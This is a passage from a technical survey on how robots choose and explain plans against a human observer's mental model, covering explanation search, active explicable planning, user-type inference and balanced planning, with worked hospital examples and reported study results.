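Suppose again that, with probability 0.7, the supervisor missed the morning's bulletin, which reported both the rubble and the ice, and has heard of neither. The robot mentions only the rubble. If she missed the bulletin, she corrects her map and accepts the loading bay. If she read it, she still expects ice. The explanation therefore works with probability 0.7.

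The formulas give 0, because P(φ | ε) keeps only the worlds in which the corridor was already blocked, and the ramp is icy in all of them. That would be right if the supervisor had read the bulletin but was unsure whether to trust it, because hearing about the rubble would then make her more confident about the ice too. The answer is wrong if she has a definite belief and only the robot is uncertain about what she believes. The two calculations agree when the beliefs are independent, but a designer with a set of candidate models should generally use robustness, which corrects each model separately.

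### Finding explanations through contradictions

To find an explanation, the program adds the negation of φ to the robot's knowledge base, which makes the set contradictory. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a contradictory group of statements that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. Removing the negation of φ from such a group leaves an explanation in which every statement is needed. A minimal correction set is a group of statements whose removal ends every contradiction, where removing only some of them would not be enough.

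For example, the robot might have to explain why it can't use the north corridor. It knows that:

1. the only way into the corridor is through a fire door;
2. rubble blocks the fire door;
3. the fire door is locked;
4. the robot has no key.

Statements 1 and 2 explain the problem, and so do 1, 3 and 4. If we keep the denial fixed, the minimal correction sets are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Every explanation shares at least one statement with every correction set, since otherwise removing that set would leave a contradiction in place. A set that overlaps with every set in a collection is called a hitting set. The minimal unsatisfiable subsets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the correction sets, and the reverse is also true. This is the duality that the algorithm uses:

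- It knows no correction sets at first, so the smallest hitting set is empty. Saying nothing explains nothing, and a solver finds the correction set {1}.
- The smallest hitting set is now {1}. The fire door alone doesn't rule out the corridor, and the solver finds {2, 3}.
- The algorithm tries {1, 3}, which hits both sets. This isn't enough either, because the robot might have a key, and the solver finds {2, 4}.
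- The smallest set that hits all three is {1, 2}. It rules out the corridor, so the robot gives this explanation.

No explanation can be shorter, because every explanation must include at least one element of each correction set found so far. The program also avoids listing every correction set in advance, since their number can grow exponentially.

For a particular listener, the program first sets aside her beliefs that conflict with the robot's. It then looks for the fewest statements that, together with her other beliefs, explain φ, and tells her which of the conflicting beliefs to drop.

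The probabilistic version first finds the k most probable worlds in which φ is true. It keeps only the robot's statements that are true in all k worlds, reducing k if they don't entail φ, and searches them for an explanation ε. The total probability of the k worlds is a lower limit on P(ε). In one of the preprint's examples, two rival explanations have probabilities of 0.64 and 0.77, and using the two most probable worlds leads to the more probable explanation. The limit is on how plausible the explanation was beforehand, so a limit of 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of possible listeners will be convinced.

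The final step of the preprint's pseudocode ignores the weights and treats the listener's beliefs as certain. In the four-world example, the supervisor's belief base contains both the rubble and the rule, so the program would give no explanation, even though her belief in the loading bay is only 0.73. A designer could fix this by calculating P(φ | ε) for each proposed explanation ε and continuing the search until that probability passes a chosen threshold. This would take more computing time, because calculating these probabilities is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle.

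### Results on test problems

Vasileiou and colleagues tested the method on about 30 to 40 each of standard planning problems, scheduling problems and random logical formulas. To simulate a listener, they deleted between 10% and 50% of the statements in the robot's knowledge base and removed parts of an equal share. They assigned the weights at random, used k = 200 and stopped each run after 500 seconds. The table compares the method with the version that ignores probabilities.

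| Problems | Statements deleted | Without probabilities | With probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 10% | 25 of 37 solved, 67.0 s | 28 of 37 solved, 59.7 s |
| Planning | 50% | 22 of 37 solved, 84.3 s | 24 of 37 solved, 89.9 s |
| Scheduling | 10% | 33 of 35 solved, 51.4 s | 33 of 35 solved, 33.1 s |
| Scheduling | 50% | 30 of 34 solved, 34.4 s | 30 of 34 solved, 21.5 s |
| Random | 10% | 27 of 32 solved, 30.4 s | 21 of 32 solved, 12.3 s |
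| Random | 50% | 24 of 32 solved, 3.8 s | 20 of 31 solved, 0.5 s |

The probabilistic method is often faster because it searches among fewer statements. In a separate test without a listener, raising k from 1 to 200 cut the average time on planning problems from 82.0 to 45.2 seconds. On planning problems with a listener, the method's average time was slightly longer at every level of deletion above 10%, but it solved two more problems at each of those levels and was faster on the problems that both methods solved. On the random formulas, it failed mainly at the first step, where the solver often ran out of time looking for the 200 most probable worlds.

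These tests measured speed and length but not gain or power, and no people took part, so they can't show whether explanations with more power are more convincing.

Vasileiou and colleagues leave two problems for later work: where the listener's belief base comes from, and what to do when the robot's own model is uncertain. If the hospital robot were only 80% sure that the rubble was still there, it shouldn't try to make the supervisor certain of it. Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) begin to address the second problem in *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*. They compare the probability of an outcome under the agent's model with its probability under the user's, and look for the lowest-cost changes to the user's model that remove the difference.

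### Covering 90% or everyone

An explanation can be much shorter if its required probability of success is below 100%. Suppose the supervisor probably thinks that the north corridor is open. She might also be making any of five mistakes, such as thinking that the ramp is icy or that a lift is running. Each has a probability of 2%, independently of the others, and any one of them would make another route look better.

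If the robot mentions only the rubble, its explanation works with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.90. To reach certainty, it has to make five more corrections. If each takes 5 seconds, they add 25 seconds to every delivery. The short explanation is better on average if clearing up a misunderstanding takes less than 25/0.096 seconds, or about 4 minutes and 20 seconds.

That average doesn't show which supervisors get the explanations that fail in the remaining 10% of cases. People's mistaken beliefs tend to last, so the same supervisors may get failed explanations repeatedly. A night supervisor who never sees the bulletins may get a useless explanation on every shift, while her colleagues on the day shift save 25 seconds each time. If she stops the robot because its route makes no sense to her, a patient waits longer for the medical kit. Gain and power don't measure who is affected or how badly,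 because they depend only on probabilities.

A designer can weigh each mistake by the harm it would do. Suppose a supervisor who mistakenly believes there is ice would stop the robot on the ramp and delay the kit by 20 minutes. If the probability of this is 2%, the expected delay is 24 seconds, so a 5-second correction is worthwhile. A supervisor who mistakenly thinks the lift is running might lose only a minute asking about it. At the same probability, the expected delay is 1.2 seconds, so the robot can leave the lift out of its explanation.

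The robot could also give the short explanation first and make the other corrections only if the supervisor objects. This would add about 2.4 seconds on average instead of 25. But it works only if she has time to object, and a commander in a collapsing building may simply overrule the robot.

### Choosing what to say by how much it informs

Other researchers choose statements by how much they would reduce the user's uncertainty. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (from a 2022 conference, put online in 2025) uses this approach to describe a robot's plan. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the goals, starting facts and plans that the user might attribute to it. A statement's information gain is the increase in the logarithm of the probability assigned to the robot's real plan and beliefs. If the supervisor considers four plans equally likely, "I will load the kit" provides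 no information if all four include it, while "I will climb the ramp" provides 2 bits if only one does.

Persiani and Hellström tested this with ten people, who read descriptions of a warehouse robot's plan one action at a time and guessed its goal from three options. When the most informative actions came first, participants were right 85% of the time after reading a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. To do as well, they needed half the plan when it was described backwards and almost all of it when it was described in order. The informative descriptions usually began with the objects the robot would collect and the door it would leave by. The study didn't measure whether participants thought the plan was a good one.

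In *Learning Human Perception Dynamics for Informative Robot Communication*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) study an operator whose beliefs change during the task. The operator uses an inaccurate map to guide a robot through a simulated maze. At each step, the robot can move or send the operator a picture from one of eight camera angles. A neural network predicts which walls the operator will add to or remove from the map after seeing the picture, and the planner adds the expected number of changes to the reward for completing the task.

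Chen and colleagues trained the network on map edits by more than 50 people. On new data, the overlap between predicted and actual edits was 0.352 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.335 for a simpler model based on distance. In a study with ten participants, the robot did about as well at the task as robots that people steered or instructed directly, and it used significantly less communication. Eye-tracking suggested that participants also had a lower mental load. But the information reward counts every change to the operator's map equally, including mistaken changes and changes to parts of the maze that don't affect the route.

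The robot can also use uncertainty to decide when to ask a question. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a robot asks about a person's goal only when the entropy of its beliefs, −Σ p log p, exceeds the penalty for interrupting. Four equally likely goals have an entropy of 2 bits, while two goals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have about 0.47. If the hospital robot used this rule to check the supervisor's beliefs, it might not ask when it was 90% sure, even if the supervisor would hit the emergency stop in the other 10% of cases.

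## Learning which model the observer holds while acting

So far, the robot's candidate set has stayed fixed, except when the robot asks questions as part of a conditional explanation. During a long task, the supervisor reacts to the robot's actions, answers its questions and changes her mind as she watches. The robot can use all of this to narrow the set.

### Predicting how the observer's beliefs change

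Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, drop the assumption that the observer's expectations stay fixed during a plan. In their example, a robot collects four valuables, A to D, from a burning building. Its supervisor expects it to take the shortest path, which collects D first. But the robot is sensitive to heat and avoids long corridors near the fire, so it collects C first and then D. Its optimal plan would next take a short passage beside the fire to reach A. This would confuse the supervisor, because she has just worked out that the robot avoids fire. Taking a detour to collect B before A is slightly worse than the optimal plan, but by then she expects the detour.

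They call this active explicable planning. The problem consists of the robot's model, the initial state, the goal and an initial belief b₀, which is a probability distribution over the possible mental models. The robot looks for the plan π that maximises

E(π) − γc(π),

where c(π) is the plan's cost, γ is a weight and E(π) is its active explicability.

To calculate E(π), the planner goes through the plan one action at a time. At each step, for each candidate model, it lists the plans that reach the goal from the current state at no more than ζ times the lowest cost in that model, with ζ slightly above 1. A listed plan that costs x more than the lowest-cost plan gets a weight proportional to e^(−βx), so the observer is more likely to expect lower-cost plans. The probability that she expects an action under one model is the total weight of the listed plans that begin with it. The planner averages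 this probability over the models, weighted by its current belief about which one she holds, and then over all the steps, so E(π) is an expected value across the models rather than a worst case.

The belief also changes after each action. The planner assumes that the observer first considers which robot models R could have produced the action aₜ, and then revises her own model from M′ to M:

bₜ(M) ∝ Σ over M′ and R of bₜ₋₁(M′) × P(R) × P(aₜ | R) × P(M | M′, R)

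The last term describes how readily she changes her mind, and the paper gives no formula for it.

In the hospital, suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the supervisor believing that the north corridor is open. It then turns towards the loading bay, which makes sense only if the corridor is blocked. If a supervisor who believed the corridor was open has a 50% chance of changing their mind on seeing this, the probability falls to 0.35, and the robot can expect the supervisor to be less surprised from then on.

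The definition of E(π) is generous here because each action is scored using the belief that the observer holds after seeing it. The turn towards the loading bay would score 0.65, although only 30% of possible supervisors expected it beforehand.

Hanni and Zhang first tested the belief update in Blocksworld with four uncertain features, which gave 16 candidate models. Over ten problems, with the belief carried forward from one to the next, the probability of the robot's true model rose steadily but slowly. They attribute the slow rise to the models being very similar and each containing some plan that began with the observed action. Adding up to 40% noise to the observations slowed the rise further but didn't reverse it.

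They also compared active explicable plans with optimal ones on four Blocksworld problems. The two plans had the same cost on all four problems and the same explicability score on three. On the other, the active plan scored 0.437 and the optimal plan 0.388. These results therefore provide little evidence about the trade-off between cost and explicability.

The taxi study is more informative. Sixty people, 20 for each schedule, watched a taxi choose four of eight guests to pick up. Guests who were further away paid double. The researchers told participants it was early morning so that they would assume light traffic, but traffic was heavy.

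| Schedule | Guests (far ones in bold) | Payoff | Active explicability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | **G**, C, **B**, F | 5.2 | 0.123 |
| Explicable | **G**, **B**, **A**, **H** | −2.4 | 0.161 |
| Active explicable | **G**, C, D, E | 4.2 | 0.143 |

The active schedule loses 1.0 of payoff and closes about half of the explicability gap, while the ordinary explicable schedule loses 7.6 and closes all of it. If payoff counts as negative cost, the planner picks the active schedule when γ is between about 0.003 and 0.02.

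Participants who saw the active schedule came to believe that traffic was heavy. Those who saw the optimal schedule gave mixed answers, and those who saw the explicable one still thought that traffic was light. Participants also reported a lower workload with the active schedule, although the difference from the explicable schedule was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.064). So people revise their beliefs while they watch. The study is weaker evidence that participants found the active schedule explicable, because the researchers asked them about traffic and workload and took explicability from the planner's own score.

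The planner narrows the candidate set by predicting what the observer will conclude, without monitoring her. If she was looking away when the robot turned, the prediction is wrong and the robot cannot detect the error.

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, compared predicting what people have learned with testing them on it. Their robot shows people examples of its behaviour so they can infer its reward function. It keeps many guesses about what the person thinks the rewards are, and each example lowers the weight of the guesses that don't fit it. One group saw examples that the robot had chosen in advance from these predictions. Another group also took tests, and the robot used their answers to update its guesses and gave extra examples where they had gone wrong. When the 204 participants later predicted the robot's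 behaviour in new situations, regret was 0.24 for the tested group and 0.42 for the other.

Some of this gain probably came from the tests, since people learn by being tested. A third group had tests and corrections but no extra examples, and its regret of 0.29 didn't differ significantly from that of either other group. The three groups rated their own understanding about equally, so a robot that asked people whether they understood might not have found out that some of them didn't. A later study with the same kind of model, *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), returned to a fixed curriculum aimed at the misconceptions that learners have as a group.

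### Learning the types of user

*Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) uses the observer's reactions as evidence of which model they hold. It assumes that users fall into a few types, with similar beliefs within each type, and the system first has to discover what the types are. In the main example, a robot takes a disaster victim to a shelter, and there are five types of supervisor, each with two false beliefs. Type B supervisors think that picking up a first-aid kit is a waste of effort and that the robot shouldn't cross fences. Type E supervisors think that refuelling is a waste of effort and that the robot shouldn't cross puddles.

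Nobody has to write down a mental model. Instead, earlier users answer questions of the form "If the robot had told you this, would this step make sense to you?" The program then goes through five stages:

1. It trains a classifier for each person that predicts their answers.
2. It uses the classifier to find the smallest set of messages that would make every step make sense to that person.
3. It groups people who need similar messages, trying every possible number of groups.
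4. For each number of groups, it counts the disagreements, which are cases where two people in one group judged the same step differently after the same messages. The count drops as the number of groups rises and levels off once each group contains one type, so the program picks the point where the curve bends.
5. It pools the answers in each group and trains one classifier per type.

In tests with three simulated users of each type, this method found the right groups in the disaster example and in most versions of a second domain, where a robot moves between four rooms. It failed in the second domain when there were four types of user. Two types had different beliefs, but every step they had seen made sense to both, so the program merged them.

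### Identifying the type during the conversation

When the robot meets a new user, it shows its plan one step at a time and adds explanations where it chooses. After each step, the user marks every step so far as expected or unexpected. The robot then multiplies its belief in each user type by the probability that a user of that type would give those labels, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

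Suppose types B and E are equally likely, and the robot picks up the first-aid kit without explaining why, accepting that this may confuse the supervisor in order to learn about her type. A type B supervisor would mark the action as unexpected with probability 0.9, and a type E supervisor with probability 0.1. If she marks it as unexpected, the robot's belief in type B rises from 0.5 to 0.9. It can then explain the kit, and explain fences before it reaches one.

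A weakness of the update is that it counts the labels for all earlier steps again each time. If she marks the kit as expected, the robot's belief in type E rises to 0.9. If she leaves that label alone at the next step, the belief rises to about 0.99, although she has told the robot nothing new. The interface in the user study kept earlier labels by default, so one careless click could make the robot increasingly confident in the wrong type.

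Soni and colleagues formulate the conversation as a partially observable MDP (POMDP) so that the robot can decide what to say. The hidden part of the state is the user's type, and the visible part is the steps shown, the messages given or waiting to be given, and the user's labels. The robot can add a message or move on to the next step. Each message carries a penalty of λ. Each step the user labels unexpected carries a penalty of 1 on that turn and on every later turn until the robot explains it.

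Exact methods can't solve POMDPs with this many steps and messages, so the paper tries approximations. The simplest, QMDP, computes each action's value for each type as if the type were known, then averages these values using the current belief. It never acts purely to learn the type. A second method, POMCP, simulates two steps ahead and can plan to gather information. The table gives the results for λ = 1. The last three columns show how much each method's cost exceeds that of a robot that already knows the type.

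| Domain | Cost if type is known | QMDP | Lookahead | One classifier for all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 7.40 |
| Disaster rescue | 1.73 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 12.06 |

Looking ahead brought no benefit. Soni and colleagues had suspected this, because a robot that guesses the wrong type soon gets an unexpected label and corrects itself. In the disaster domain, the total cost was about 54% higher than for a robot that knows the type. They describe the results as quite close to that robot's, which is fair in comparison with the last column.

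Forty people took part in the user study. The researchers assigned each person one of five types, taught them that type's beliefs and tested whether they remembered. Half got personalised explanations and half got "conformant" ones, which aimed to make each step explicable to all five types.

| Average per participant | Conformant | Personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 120.5 s | 100.9 s |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 |
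| Quiz score (out of 4) | 2.6 | 3.45 |

All three differences were significant at the 5% level. This is some of the best evidence in the literature that hedged explanations burden the listener. Participants who heard a conformant explanation were puzzled by more steps than the other participants, even though such an explanation should leave no step unexpected. They may have lost track of what the robot had told them, which would fit their lower quiz scores. Some explanations may also have been incomplete, because the conformant version in this study minimised total inexplicability across the types without guaranteeing to remove it.

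The comparison of times also favours personalisation, because both groups labelled every step although only the personalised robot needed the labels. Outside the experiment, a conformant robot could explain its plan without asking the listener to label anything. Participants had also learned their beliefs from the researchers, so each belonged to a type the robot knew.

More recent systems update beliefs about the user in a similar way. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, had people argue with an AI assistant about whether a venue suited a company event. Participants rated their confidence in each argument, and the program shifted probability towards the models that fitted their ratings. If a rating corresponds to a probability of 0.67 and two of eight equally likely models agree with the argument, those two share 0.67 and the other six share 0.33. The program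 also learned how each person used the rating scale. It then predicted how the 184 participants would rank four opinions in the next round, and its predictions were significantly better with data from three rounds than with data from one or two.

The robot can't count on getting such ratings. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adapts the tone and detail of plan explanations to the user's attention and understanding, which are hidden variables in a POMDP. Feedback is optional because many people won't give it. Without it, the system depends on predictions, as active explicable planning does.

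### Asking only what changes the plan

A robot that can ask questions still has to choose which ones to ask. *Knowing When to Ask* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a search-and-rescue drone that takes spoken instructions and may not know which object the operator means or which obstacles it can get past. This uncertainty is about the joint task, and the drone has no model of what the operator believes about it.

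The drone settles the target first, asking the operator if several objects remain likely. It then searches for routes and records which uncertain obstacles each route assumes to be passable. The result is a list of routes from shortest to longest, with the conditions under which each is the right one. Finally, it uses dynamic programming to find the cheapest way of questioning the operator. If s is what the drone knows so far, the lowest expected cost of the remaining questions is

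V(s) = min over U of [λ₁ + |U|λ₂ + expected V after the answers],

where U is the set of obstacles it asks about next, λ₁ is the cost of interrupting the operator and λ₂ is the cost of checking one obstacle. V(s) is 0 once only one route can be the right one. In the tests, λ₁ was 10 and λ₂ was 1.

Suppose the hospital robot used this method because it didn't know whether the north corridor and the ramp were clear. Asking about both at once costs 12. Asking about the corridor first costs 11, plus another 11 for a second question only if the corridor is blocked. If the corridor is clear with probability 0.95, asking about it first costs 11.55 on average, slightly less than asking about both. If the probability is below 10/11, the robot should ask about both together.

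The formula leaves out how long the routes are, so the drone asks until it is certain of the right route, even if the alternatives differ by only a few seconds. The method finds the best way to become certain but doesn't weigh the benefit of certainty against the interruption.

Fang and colleagues ran 20 simple simulated scenarios, each with one type of uncertainty, and 5 complex ones with several. They repeated each scenario five times. They also flew a real drone with three spoken commands.

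| | Never asks | Asks about everything | Asks selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simple scenarios | 71% | 100% | 100% |
| Success, complex scenarios | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Success, real drone | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Questions, real drone | 0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

In the simulations, selective questioning needed 56.8% fewer queries than asking about everything, and with the real drone it needed 51.9% fewer. In two of the three real commands, the operator hadn't said which box held the medicine, so a drone that didn't ask had to guess. The researchers chose the penalties for interrupting and checking, and they didn't measure how much the questions bothered anyone.

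The same calculation could work for mental models. The robot would ask about the supervisor's beliefs and stop once one plan was best under every remaining model. Nobody seems to have tested this. The robot would have to treat her answers only as evidence about her mental model. Suppose rubble blocks the north corridor, but the supervisor says it is clear because her map is old. Her answer shows the robot what she believes, but if the robot also used it to update its own map, it could drive into the rubble.

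The robot can gather some evidence without asking questions. In a second mode, Fang and colleagues' drone guesses which task a person is heading for from their position and direction of movement. With the real drone, its top guess was right 95% of the time, and cooperative tasks took 25.4% less time than with a drone that ignored the person. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a household robot that estimates a person's beliefs from what they could have seen. If the hospital robot had passed the supervisor in the north corridor that morning, it could assume she knew about the rubble. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, someone who asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup evidently thinks the robot can see one.

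### When finding out beats hedging

In the three-route example with p = 0.6, the hedged route C has the lowest expected score for a single delivery, at 3.4, followed by B at 4.0. But starting with B is better than always taking C if the robot repeats the delivery for the same observer and she shows when she is surprised. B scores 0 under M1 and 10 under M2, so her reaction leaves little doubt about which model she holds. From the second delivery onwards, the robot can take the route she expects and score 0. The expected total is then 4.0 however many deliveries there are, while always taking C gives an expected total of 6.8 after two.

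Over enough deliveries, even a robot that minimises only its worst-case total should start with A rather than always take C. If it starts with A, its worst total is 8, because A scores 8 under M1 and later deliveries score 0. Always taking C scores up to 4 per delivery, so its worst total reaches 12 after three. A long horizon therefore favours learning which model the person holds, and the robot can lengthen the horizon by remembering people between tasks. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a robot that keeps a memory of each user for this purpose, although its effect on users is still untested.

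Asking the observer is even better if the question bothers her little and the answer arrives before the robot has to leave. The robot then scores 0 from the first delivery, and the only penalty is the bother of the question. When p is 0.6, knowing which model she holds is worth 3.4, so asking is worthwhile for a single delivery if the question bothers her less than a score of 3.4 would. But people may come to resent questions. In the harder of Lee and colleagues' two tasks, participants who had tests without extra examples found the lessons less usable than participants who had no tests.

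Starting with B also assumes that the robot will be allowed to keep working after its first mistake. In Soni and colleagues' system, a wrong guess leads to one more step marked unexpected, which the robot explains at the next turn. In the hospital, a score of 10 might lead the supervisor to press the emergency stop and ban the robot from the ward, leaving it no later deliveries in which to use what it had learned. If she can't answer a question before the kit has to leave, the robot must choose its first route without evidence. It should then take C, which never scores more than 4, ask her on the way and use the answer next time. Fang and colleagues' drone has a similar default when it reads a person's movements. Until one task has a probability of at least 0.5, the drone keeps its current target or, if it has none, goes to the nearest task.

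The trouble with C is that it teaches the robot almost nothing. It scores 3 under M1 and 4 under M2, and the robot is unlikely to see the difference in her reaction. By Bayes' rule, the odds of M1 against M2 change only by the ratio

P(reaction | M1) / P(reaction | M2),

which is close to 1 for a route that both observers find equally odd. A robot that hedges and waits for evidence may go on hedging indefinitely, so it has to ask or deliberately try another route.

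A fully explicable action doesn't help the robot learn which model the observer holds either, because both possible observers expect it and neither reacts. All three taxi schedules began with guest G, the nearest of the far guests, a choice that fitted both light and heavy traffic. Soni and colleagues' program merged two user types for the same reason. The merger does no harm while the robot takes only steps that both types accept, but the robot's belief about the user won't help the first time it does something that only one type would expect.

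## Choosing the plan and the explanation together

A robot that expects its route to surprise an observer can change the route or explain it. The better choice can depend on how long the detour and the explanation would be. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) proposed choosing the plan and the explanation in a single search, which they call balanced planning. They published a revised version in 2019 as *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*.

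In the paper's main example, a Fetch robot has to photograph part of a damaged building. Its human commander expects it to take a path that rubble now blocks. The robot's best route uses a passage that the collapse opened up. The commander will see that this route is best only after three corrections to her model: the expected path is blocked, and two stretches of the new passage are clear. The robot could instead clear some rubble from a corridor she already knows about. This takes more work but needs only one correction, that the expected path is blocked.

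### Trading corrections against detours

The robot looks for a plan π and a set of corrections E that minimise

|E| + α × (C(π) − C*),

where |E| is the number of corrections, C(π) is the cost of the plan in the robot's model, and C* is the cost of the robot's best plan. The robot must be able to carry out π, and π must be optimal in the mental model after the corrections. The weight α is the number of corrections the robot would make to avoid one unit of extra cost. If clearing the rubble added 4 units, for example, the robot would clear it when 1 + 4α is less than 3, which means when α is below 0.5.

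Like the search for a minimally complete explanation, the search corrects the mental model one statement at a time, but it has no fixed plan to explain:

1. For each model it reaches, it finds the optimal plans and picks the one that costs the robot least.
2. It calculates the objective for that plan and remembers the best result so far.
3. It stops when it reaches a model in which one of the optimal plans is also the robot's own best plan, and returns the best result it has found.

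Stopping there is safe because the search tries smaller sets of corrections first. Any model it hasn't reached needs at least as many corrections, and the extra cost can't be negative. The weight α affects only how results are compared, so a designer can change it without repeating the search.

When α is 0, the robot picks the plan that needs the fewest corrections, regardless of its cost. In the damaged building, even that plan needs one correction, which earlier explicable planners could not provide.

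When α is high, the robot keeps to its best plan and explains it. If several plans are equally good, it picks the one that is easiest to explain. A robot that chooses its plan before considering explanations can't do this. Chakraborti and colleagues say that setting α to the total number of differences between the two models is enough to guarantee that the robot picks a best plan. The guarantee depends on the units, because it assumes that any worse plan is at least one unit worse. A designer who measured a hospital robot's journeys in hours instead of minutes would need a much higher α.

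Finding every optimal plan in every model takes too long, so an approximate version of the search considers only the first optimal plan it finds in each model. It can miss a good combination of plan and explanation if the robot can't carry out that plan but could carry out another optimal one. On six test problems, the search took between 1 and 45 seconds when the models differed in two ways, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they differed in ten. The robot runs the search before it acts, so the observer doesn't have to wait for an answer to a question.

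### How people responded to balanced plans

In the 2019 study, 27 participants played the commander in a game. Each saw 12 maps with a robot's plan drawn on them and had to judge whether the plan was optimal. They gained 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The researchers also threatened a 400-point penalty for approving a plan that the robot couldn't carry out, although no such plans appeared.

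Two of the maps had all three kinds of plan, and participants gave 54 responses to them: 13 to explicable plans, 12 to balanced plans and 29 to robot-optimal plans. Participants asked for an explanation almost a third of the time when the plan was optimal on their own map and about 75% to 80% of the time when it wasn't, with similar rates for balanced and robot-optimal plans. Chakraborti and colleagues predicted this, because a balanced plan still looks wrong until the robot explains it. But 12 responses to balanced plans are too few to show that people treat the two kinds of plan alike. Counting requests for explanations also doesn't show whether shorter explanations were easier to understand.

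Across all the maps, the average number of corrections and the average plan cost were:

| Plan | Corrections | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable | none | 16 |

If these averages came from a single map, the objective would be 2.5 for the robot's best plan, 1 + 3α for the balanced plan, and 10.5α for the explicable plan. The balanced plan would be best for α between about 0.13 and 0.5. These thresholds are rough because the averages come from different sets of maps, but they suggest that avoiding the last correction adds much more to the plan's cost than avoiding the earlier ones. The balanced plan needs 1.5 fewer corrections than the robot's best plan and costs 3 units more. The explicable plan needs one fewer again and costs another 7.5.

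Participants also differed in how often they wanted explanations. They seemed to fall into two groups, one much more cautious than the other, so an average α might suit neither. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning α for each person.

### Actions that inform

In balanced planning, the robot delivers its explanation separately from its plan, but an observer can also learn from what the robot does. In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) treat messages as actions within the plan and let ordinary actions change the observer's beliefs too. They call the result a self-explaining plan.

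The method turns the whole problem into a classical planning problem. Each fact has one copy for the world and one for the observer's belief, as in the planner that minimises the inexplicability score first. This method adds a third group of facts, which records the corrections the robot has made. The robot can take an action only if its preconditions hold in the world and the observer believes they hold.

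Suppose the robot can drive along a corridor only if the corridor is clear, but the observer thinks the robot can drive over debris. In the combined problem, driving requires the corridor to be clear in the world. If the robot has told her that it can't drive over debris, driving also requires her to believe the corridor is clear. One correction can therefore make another necessary, and the planner accounts for this when choosing what to tell her.

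Some actions inform the observer. If she thinks a door is locked and then sees the robot open it, she can conclude that it wasn't locked. The designer adds this conclusion to the action's effects, so the robot doesn't have to mention the lock.

Sreedharan and colleagues show how the cost of a message changes the robot's choices in a search-and-rescue example. Most actions cost 10, and going through a door costs 20. When each message costs 1, the robot takes its best route and uses two messages to tell the commander that one path is clear and another is blocked. When each message costs 100, it goes through a door that the commander thinks is locked, and tells her only about the blocked path. The route through the door costs 100 instead of 80 (counting one move that the printed plan leaves out) but needs one fewer message, so it becomes the better choice once a message costs more than 20. If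 the planner penalizes surprising the commander instead of ruling it out, the robot takes the same route and sends no messages.

These plans still need a separate check, because the combined problem ensures only that the observer thinks the robot's plan will work, and she may believe another plan is better. Each time the planner reaches the goal, it tests whether the plan is optimal in her updated model. Because this test comes at the end, it doesn't detect any confusion she feels while the robot is driving towards a door she thinks is locked.

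The main advantage over searching through models is that the robot can use ordinary planners' heuristics, which estimate how far a partial plan is from the goal. The new method is also complete, meaning that, given enough time, it will find a solution if one exists. Sreedharan and colleagues compared it with the approximate version of balanced planning on 15 problems in each of five domains.

| Domain | Solved by the combined method | Solved by searching models |
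|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 13 |
| Elevator | 15 | 1 |
| Gripper | 5 | 6 |
| Driverlog | 4 | 2 |
| Satellite | 2 | 0 |

The combined method solved 39 of the 75 problems and the search through models solved 22, but 14 of the 17 extra problems came from Elevator. The reported running times are hard to interpret because the stated limit was 30 minutes per problem, yet several of the averages are longer. In these tests, the robot gave all its messages before its first move, so the results don't show how long it takes to plan messages given partway through the plan.

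Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2024), in *Planning with mental models*, bring balanced and self-explaining plans together in one journal article.

### Planning for several candidate models

Both methods start from a single mental model that the robot knows. Sreedharan and colleagues leave uncertainty about that model for later work, and Chakraborti and colleagues say that an agent can only plan and explain with what it knows. Nobody seems to have published a balanced planner for a set of candidate models, so what follows extends their methods.

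The first change is that the robot's plan must be optimal in every corrected candidate model, as with a conformant explanation, or in enough of them that their total probability reaches a chosen threshold.

This makes it harder to find a plan, because each corrected candidate has its own optimal plans and the robot needs one that is optimal in all of them. The approximate search becomes riskier, because the first optimal plan it finds in one candidate may not be optimal in the others, even if a shared optimal plan exists. For an annotated model, the robot could still test each plan in only the easiest and hardest candidates. If no shared optimal plan exists, the robot has to make more corrections.

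The combined planning problem also grows with the number of candidate models, because it needs one copy of each fact for the world and one for each candidate. With 16 candidates, there are 17 copies of each fact. Each message changes the observer's beliefs in all 16 candidates, and the robot can take an action only if the observer would think it possible in every one.

If the robot relies on an action to inform the human, that action has to inform her under every candidate model. Suppose she watches the robot open a door. She learns that the door was unlocked if she thinks the robot has no key, but if she thinks it has one, she can't tell whether the door was locked. When a later step makes sense only if the door was unlocked, the robot has to tell her that it was, or choose a plan that makes sense either way.

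The three-route example shows how this affects the choice between explaining and taking a detour. Routes A, B and C really take 10, 12 and 16 minutes. An observer with M1 thinks they take 14, 6 and 9, and one with M2 thinks they take 15, 25 and 19. Suppose each travel time the robot states counts as one correction.

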